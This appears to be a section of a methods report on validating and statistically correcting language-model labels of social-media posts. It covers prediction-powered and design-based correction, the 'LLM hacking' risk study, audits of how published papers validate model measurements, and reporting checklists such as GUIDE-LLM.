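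Von Bubnoff and colleagues studied medical mistrust using a model that labelled 19,159 of 101,963 Reddit posts as mistrustful, or 18.8 percent. Treating those labels as correct would give a margin of error of only 0.2 points. On the 200 posts that people also read, the model flagged 36 and the human majority flagged 33, so the model overestimated mistrust by 1.5 points. Applying the formula gives a corrected estimate of 17.3 percent, with a margin of 4.9 points. The 200 human labels alone give 16.5 percent, with a margin of 5.1 points, so the model's labels for the other 101,763 posts made the estimate hardly any more precise.

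### When correction gains little

The method in its basic form is more precise than human labels alone only if V(*f* − *Y*) is smaller than V(*Y*). When misses and false alarms are about equally common, the model's error rate must be below π(1 − π). This limit is 25 percent if half of the posts express the construct, 9 percent if a tenth do, and 1 percent if one in a hundred does. In the mistrust study the limit is 13.8 percent, and the model was wrong on 12.5 percent of the posts.

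A later version reduces the weight on the model's labels when they match the human ones poorly. With a very large collection and the ideal weight, *n* human labels are then worth:

effective number of human labels = *n* / (1 − ρ²)

Here ρ is the correlation between the model's labels and the human ones. A correlation of 0.5 increases the effective size of the human sample by a third, and a correlation of 0.9 multiplies it by about five. In the mistrust study, ρ was 0.56, so the 200 human labels are equivalent to about 290, however many more posts the model labels.

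Angelopoulos and colleagues said that the weighted version always improves on human labels alone. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) showed that this is guaranteed only for large samples, because the team has to estimate the weight from the same few human labels. For normally distributed data, the weighted version helps only if the correlation ρ is greater than 1/√(*n* − 2), which is about 0.10 for 100 human labels and 0.21 for 25. Most usable classifiers easily exceed this threshold on the whole collection, but some may not when the team corrects each small subgroup separately. Mani and colleagues also found that using the same labels to choose the weight and calculate the interval tends to make the interval too narrow. They recommend splitting the labels in two, which raises the required correlation somewhat.

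Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates*, compared the two methods on four collections of texts, with labels from BERT, DeepSeek v3, Phi-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They measured how close each method came to the results of a regression using expert labels for every text. On average, both methods did better than the expert labels alone, and design-based supervised learning did best. But on a misinformation dataset, design-based supervised learning did worse than the expert labels alone at every sample size, and the researchers couldn't explain why. With fewer than 200 expert labels, the corrections became unstable.

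Camuffo and colleagues say that experts typically need to label 5 to 10 percent of a collection to correct for a model's labelling errors. A percentage is the wrong guide for large collections, because precision depends mainly on the number of human labels. Under this rule, the 371,000 tweets that Oh and colleagues' model labelled would require at least 18,500 human labels. That is far more than the team would need to correct figures for a common label, but perhaps too few for monthly figures on a rare one.

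Most studies that use a fine-tuned encoder keep only its most probable label for each post and discard the probabilities, which would take little extra work to keep. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) reports that keeping all the probabilities can make corrected regressions more precise. This is plausible, because posts with probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 get the same label but aren't equally likely to be true cases.

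### How often annotation choices change a conclusion

*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) measured how often errors in a model's labels lead to a wrong conclusion. The study had 18 models label texts for 37 tasks from 21 published datasets, which included tweets, news articles and party manifestos, using five to seven prompts per task. The models included GPT-4o and open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Newer models have since overtaken all of them.

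They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, each about whether a label was more common in one group of texts than in another. One example is whether tweets containing "Trump" more often present content moderation as a problem. They ran every test once with the human labels and once with each set of model labels, and counted a conclusion as wrong if the two disagreed on whether a difference was significant, or on its direction. The overall risk is the average of the error rate where the human labels showed no difference and the error rate where they showed one:

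| | Overall risk | False differences | Missed differences | Reversed differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 31% | 26% | 32% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 32% | 26% | 32% | 5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 50% | 26% | 59% | 16% |
| Random labels | 53% | 8% | 93% | 4% |

If the models' errors had been harmless noise, false differences should have appeared in only about 5 percent of cases. Random labels produced them at close to that rate, but the best models produced them about five times as often. The models' mistakes must have been more common in one group of texts than in the other, as in the sarcasm example.

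The risk of a wrong conclusion depended heavily on the task. It was as low as 5 percent for detecting humour and above 65 percent for some models on political ideology, factuality and the framing of issues. A high F1 didn't guarantee a low risk. In one task, based on 489 essays, some labels with an F1 of 0.93 still led to the wrong conclusion half of the time. The risk was also no lower in tasks where human annotators agreed more. It was highest for results with p-values close to 0.05, the usual cut-off for significance.

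A researcher who wanted a particular result could usually get it by trying different models and prompts. For 94 percent of the hypotheses with no real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant difference. Even with only the seven best models, the figure was 70 percent. Baumann and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the model and prompt in advance and reporting every combination tested.

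They also compared 21 ways of using human labels to reduce the risk. Replacing some of the model's labels with human ones, without further correction, left false differences in 30 to 38 percent of cases, compared with about 10 percent when using 100 human labels and no model. Design-based supervised learning and a similar method also reduced false differences, but they missed real differences more often than the uncorrected mixture did, by up to 60 percentage points. With 1,000 human labels alone, the overall risk was about 20 percent, lower on average than for any method that used a model.

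This last result is limited by the size of the datasets, which contained at most about 10,000 texts. The comparison left out any dataset in which the human sample was more than 70 percent of the total, so the 1,000 human labels covered between about 10 and 70 percent of each one. They were also drawn from the full set of human labels that defined the right conclusion. In a collection of 371,000 tweets, 1,000 labels would cover 0.3 percent, and with them alone the team would miss many small differences that a full set of human labels would reveal. Correction would miss most of those differences too, because the number of human labels also limits its precision.

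The definition of a wrong conclusion also includes some harmless cases. If the human labels give a p-value of 0.04 and the model's labels give 0.06, the results count as a disagreement despite being nearly the same. Such cases can't account for the many false differences, but they probably inflate the overall risk. Baumann and colleagues did not test fine-tuned classifiers. They expect any trained model to make the same errors, but to leave researchers fewer choices to exploit.

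### When the human labels contain errors

The corrections so far treat the human labels as the truth. If the coders share a mistake, the corrected result contains it too.

*Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) extends the method to a common workflow in which two people code a sample and an expert settles the labels of only some posts. The expert reviews posts at random with known probabilities, which can be higher where the coders disagreed but must never be zero where they agreed. The extended method uses the expert's decisions to correct the coders' labels, then uses those corrected labels to correct the classifier's.

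In a simulation with 50,000 items, two coders labelled about 5,000 of them, and some items were hard for everyone. The true regression slope was 1. The standard method, which uses the coders' majority label, gave slopes that were at least 0.4 too low, and its confidence intervals never contained the true value. In the easiest of the three scenarios, the same method still estimated the overall share of true cases to within 0.1 points, because the coders' misses and false alarms cancelled out in the total but not in the regression.

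The new method's estimates were unbiased. Using only the expert's decisions also gave unbiased slopes but discarded the coders' other labels. Compared with that approach, the new method's typical error was 17 percent lower in the easiest scenario and 10 percent lower in the realistic one, but almost the same in the hardest, which had noisy coders, a weak classifier and few expert decisions. The researchers found a similar pattern with real crowdworkers' labels of personal attacks in about 116,000 Wikipedia comments.

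The realistic scenario still required about 1,250 expert decisions, more than many teams can collect. Chew and Williams show that any bias in the expert's decisions carries over directly into the estimate. For a construct on which reasonable people differ, such as offensiveness, the method estimates what this expert would have decided about every post.

### Scrambling the labels on purpose

A team without a random sample of human labels can add errors to the classifier's labels and check whether the findings hold. Gerard, Mendelsohn and Lerman (2026) did this in *Unifying Models of Intergroup Hostility in Online Discourse*, a study of 2.86 million posts from TikTok, Truth Social and Twitter during the 2024 US presidential election. They used Qwen3-14B, a prompted open model, to label six kinds of hostile rhetoric, such as separating "us" from "them" (boundary construction) and presenting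 a group as dangerous (threat construction). They then measured how strongly each of the 15 pairs of labels was associated, and found the strongest link between boundary and threat construction.

One study tested how labelling errors affected its ranking of 15 pairs. For each label, the researchers removed it from a share of the posts that had it and added it to the same number of randomly chosen posts that didn't, which kept the label's total the same. They did this 100 times for each share and compared the new rankings with the original. The rank correlation was 0.93 when they moved 10 percent of the labels, 0.85 when they moved half, and 0.88 when they moved as many as the model's measured precision suggested were wrong.

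The test shows that random errors wouldn't change the ranking much, but this result is nearly guaranteed. If the researchers randomly move half of each label's assignments to other posts, about a quarter of the overlap between any two labels remains, apart from chance matches. All 15 links between labels weaken by a similar factor, so their order barely changes.

Systematic errors are a greater danger than random ones. Threat construction appeared in 19.7 percent of the posts labelled as boundary construction. If Qwen had wrongly added the threat label to one in ten posts that only drew a boundary between groups, those errors would account for about half of the overlap. Moving labels at random can't reveal such errors, because the false overlap is already in the data.

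The precision figures are also uncertain because the researchers enriched their human-labelled set with likely cases. In that set, 262 of 600 items (44 percent) were positive, whereas the model applied each label to at most about 3 percent of posts on any platform.

A more demanding check is to work out what errors would produce the finding if it were false. In the first example, the classifier flagged 12.5 percent of group A's posts and 16.25 percent of group B's. If both groups were really 10 percent hostile and recall was 0.80 in both, false-positive rates of 5 percent in group A and 9.2 percent in group B would produce the whole gap. The team can then have people code posts from group B until they have found 500 that are not hostile, and count how many of those the classifier had flagged. If it had flagged 25, the 95 percent interval for the false-positive rate would run from about 3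 to 7 percent, and false positives alone couldn't explain the gap.

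## What published studies check and report

Social scientists who publish measurements made by a language model usually report only one kind of check, a comparison with an accepted measure of the same thing. Desai and colleagues found this by reading every such paper in a set of leading journals.

### How the audit worked

One review started with 2,143 research papers published between 2022 and September 2025 in three political science journals, *Nature Human Behaviour*, and the psychology section of the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Of these, 246 contained a term such as "LLM", "GPT" or "Claude" in the text or appendix. Two coders then looked for papers in which researchers had prompted a model to give a number or category for a social concept, such as sentiment or ideology. They found 27, all from 2023 or later, containing 50 measurement tasks. In 47 tasks the model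 labelled or coded data, and in three it stood in for survey respondents. A separate search of three sociology journals found no papers that qualified.

One researcher and an assistant each coded about half of the papers, and the researcher then reviewed the assistant's work. No two people coded the same paper independently, so the rate of agreement between coders is unknown. The counts may be slightly off, since the text gives 39 tasks with a comparison to an accepted measure and a chart gives 38. Desai and colleagues published their codes, so other researchers can check them.

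### What the papers left out

Most papers named the model and printed the prompt, but few explained how the model's reply became a label:

| Reported in the paper | Papers (of 27) | Tasks (of 50) |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 26 | 48 |
| Prompt | 22 | 45 |
| Temperature or similar settings | 11 | 26 |
| Handling of replies that gave no usable answer | 10 | 21 |
| Method of turning replies into labels | 4 | 6 |

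Discarding posts that get no usable reply can bias a study of hostile posts. Rathje and colleagues, for example, discarded posts that triggered a content filter. Suppose 10 of every 100 posts are hostile and a filter blocks two of the hostile ones. Even if the model labelled every remaining post correctly, the researcher would find hostility in 8 of 98 posts, or 8.2 percent instead of 10 percent. This problem affects only generative models, because an encoder always outputs a label.

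Researchers reported no validation for eight tasks across six papers. Five of those tasks produced data for the paper's main analysis. In one paper, the researchers had a model label headlines for four concepts but validated only the labels for the most important one. Desai and colleagues suggest that such gaps may reflect priorities more than a lack of suitable methods.

When testing the model isn't the purpose of the study, researchers probably skip validation more often than eight times in 50. In 21 of the 50 tasks, the aim was to find out how well a model does a social-science task, which requires checking its answers. If none of the eight was among those 21, researchers skipped validation in eight of the other 29 tasks, or 28 percent.

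The researchers validated the other 42 tasks in some way, but considered only one aspect of validity in 28 of them. Comparison with an accepted measure was by far the most common check. A few researchers also tested whether the measurements fitted a theory or predicted an outside quantity.

### Weak standards of comparison

Researchers compared model output with human labels or survey answers in 30 tasks. For six of these tasks, they reported no figure for agreement between coders, and for others they reported only low or moderate agreement. They mostly compared models with people by percent agreement or correlation, which can make a model look good when a construct is rare.

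In 16 tasks, researchers compared the model with another program. Eight of these tasks used a ready-made tool such as LIWC, which counts words from fixed lists, and in six of the eight the researchers didn't check that the tool worked on their own texts. In the seven tasks where researchers had built or customised the tool, for instance by fine-tuning a classifier, they always tested it.

This is the audit's only evidence about fine-tuned classifiers, because Desai and colleagues left out studies that used a model like BERT without prompting. It comes from four papers, but the difference has a plausible explanation. Fine-tuning requires labelled texts, so researchers can set some aside for testing with little extra work, while someone who uses a ready-made tool or a prompt can get results without labelling anything. But a score on held-out texts is still a comparison with coders, so these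 classifiers may have had no other kind of validation.

### Fifty posts out of 68,000

Some reference samples were very small. One study had human labels for 50 of its 68,000 posts. If a model matched 45 of those 50 labels, the 95 percent interval for its accuracy would be 79 to 96 percent, or about 3,000 to 14,500 wrong labels in the full collection. If 2 percent of the posts expressed the construct, a random sample of 50 would have a 36 percent chance of including none of them.

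*Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), a study of harmful posts about American elections, cites simulations suggesting that about 1 percent of a collection is enough to validate a classifier if reliability between coders is above 0.7. For a collection of 68,000 posts, that would be 680. If the construct appeared in 2 percent of posts, those 680 would include about 14 true cases. If the classifier found 11 of them, its true recall could be from 0.52 to 0.92. A fixed percentage is therefore a poor guide to sample size, both for testing a classifier and for correcting a study's estimates.

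### What 27 papers can support

Desai and colleagues tried to find every relevant paper in these journals, so their counts describe those journals. The counts aren't a good estimate for the rest of social science, because more than half of the tasks came from one journal and a single paper contributed ten of the 50. Validation could be worse in less selective journals and better in papers published since September 2025. The audit records only what researchers reported, and some may have done checks they didn't mention.

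A few cases are enough to show that reviewers and editors at leading journals accepted papers whose main results depended on labels with no reported validation.

### Surveys of studies that train classifiers

There doesn't seem to be a comparable audit of studies that fine-tune classifiers for social-media posts, though the closest surveys cover related questions. *Sentiment Analysis in Digital Spaces*, by Äyräväinen, Hinds and Davidson, examined 66 reviews covering 3,131 studies of sentiment in online data and found that the reviews rarely considered whether the methods were valid. According to conference notes on snurb.info, another team is reviewing papers that use language models for content analysis, but had not yet coded how the papers validated their labels. Social-media posts are especially common among those papers.

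The best evidence on the human labels behind fine-tuned classifiers comes from computational linguistics, whose datasets are often used to train them. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,667 labelling tasks in 1,603 conference and journal papers from 2018 to 2025. The papers frequently reported how researchers recruited annotators, how expert the annotators were and how much they labelled, but often left out how annotators were trained, how the team settled disagreements and how closely annotators agreed.

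The researchers used Gemini 3.1 Pro to extract these details and tested it on 41 papers that people had coded. Gemini's alpha against the final human codes was 0.606, compared with 0.585 between individual coders. Both are below the usual minimum of 0.667. Agreeing with a final code is easier than agreeing with one person, but Gemini was also close to human level when compared with the individual coders' original answers.

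The test papers were probably easier than average, because the team started with 61 and dropped 20, either because coders couldn't agree on how many labelling tasks a paper contained or because it had more than three complicated ones. Some extraction errors should not change the broad patterns across 2,667 tasks, but they may make small differences between topics or years unreliable.

Coding those 41 papers by hand cost about €6,300 in staff time. At that rate, a hand-coded audit of 200 papers on fine-tuned classifiers would cost about €31,000, which may help explain why nobody seems to have done one.

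### Four sets of standards

Desai and colleagues recommend that researchers define the construct precisely in the paper, report the full measurement procedure, and look for several kinds of evidence of validity. For human labels, they recommend a formal codebook, trained coders, more than one label per text, and a chance-corrected measure of agreement.

Lin's workflow for psychology has six stages, from defining the research goal to reporting the results. The evidence a study needs depends on its claim, so a study that uses a model only to label text needs much less than one that claims the model has a personality. For labelling, researchers should report the prompt, the split between development and test data, the standard of comparison, and how much the results change when the prompt changes.

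*ValiText* (Birkenmaier, Wagner and Lechner, 2023) is a framework for validating any text-based measure, with a separate list of steps for each method. Researchers using it justify the construct and the design, examine the model and its output, and compare the results with independent information.

In July 2026, Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues published *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science* in *Nature Human Behaviour*. A panel of experts rated 29 possible items, then voted on a revised list. The 14 items that received more than two thirds of the votes became the checklist, GUIDE-LLM.

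The four compare as follows:

| | Desai and colleagues | Lin, for labelling text | Birkenmaier and colleagues, for fine-tuned classifiers | *GUIDE-LLM* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of the construct | Yes, in the paper | Only as part of content validity | Yes | No item |
| Model version | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Comparison with human labels | Yes, with several coders | Yes, or another accepted standard | Yes | Authors say whether they did it |
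| Error rates by subgroup | Not listed | Not listed | Yes | Optional |
| Evidence independent of coders | Encouraged | Only if the design calls for it | Optional | No item |

All four sets of recommendations cover the model version and some comparison with human judgement. They differ most on problems that agreement scores can miss. Only Birkenmaier and colleagues recommend that every team compare error rates between subgroups, though a difference in those rates can create or reverse a finding. In the expert vote for GUIDE-LLM, items on bias between groups and on test posts in the training data each received less than two-thirds support and became optional.

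Lin lists external validity, which includes whether findings carry over to other populations, as not applicable to models used as research tools. This makes sense when a team labels posts from the same source as its test set, but leaving it out would be a serious omission if the team trained its classifier on news outlets' posts and then applied it to ordinary users' posts.

None of these standards requires researchers who use a model's labels to correct the downstream analysis. Desai and colleagues mention correction as one use for hand-labelled texts but say the improvements tend to be small. Gains in precision often are small, but the larger benefit of correction is an accurate margin of error, as Egami and colleagues' tests showed.

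### What they cost a small team

A team that fine-tunes a classifier has already done most of the labelling. If two coders each label 1,000 test posts at 30 seconds per post, after three practice rounds of 100 posts, the coding takes about 22 hours in total, plus meetings to discuss disagreements. Rare constructs take much longer.

The six checks that Birkenmaier and colleagues recommend for a fine-tuned model and its output need little or no new labelling. Researchers look at which words most influence the predictions, plot the output, compare known groups, read the highest-scoring posts for each label, calculate error rates by subgroup and read the misclassified posts. A careful researcher could do this in a few days. Comparing the labels with surveys or behaviour would take much longer, and Birkenmaier and colleagues leave that optional.

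Lin's test of alternative prompts mostly takes computing time, and it doesn't apply to encoders, which have no prompt to vary. GUIDE-LLM takes the least work, since a team that kept good records could probably fill it in within an afternoon. It covers fine-tuning in an item on customisation, but its creators describe language models as systems that can generate text, which fits a fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini but not RoBERTa. A team using an encoder would do better with the checklist for supervised classifiers in Birkenmaier's (2024) ValiText tutorial, which uses a fine-tuned BERT as its example.

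The tutorial also applies that checklist to a 2021 study in which Samory and colleagues trained several models, including BERT, to detect sexism in posts. The study does well on most steps. Its codebook divides sexism into four parts, and the researchers used a regression to find which posts BERT misclassified. The checklist also showed that they described how they cleaned the text for only one of their models. They relied mainly on a human-labelled test set for independent evidence.

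A common weakness of checklists is that researchers assess themselves, and Birkenmaier acknowledges that they may interpret the steps in a way that favours their results. An author can complete GUIDE-LLM by ticking "No" for human validation, leaving reviewers to object. Even so, a reviewer can notice a "No" more easily than a missing paragraph about validation.

### What journals require

Desai and colleagues urge journals to require authors to disclose their measurement procedure, define the construct and document several kinds of validation. No social-science journal appears to require all of this yet. That includes *Nature Human Behaviour*, which published GUIDE-LLM and seven of the 27 papers in the audit.

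The main computational linguistics conferences introduced the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist partway through the years that Kunilovskaya and colleagues studied. Reporting of human annotation improved over that period but remained uneven, and many papers still left out agreement figures. The checklist may have helped, but reporting might also have improved without it.
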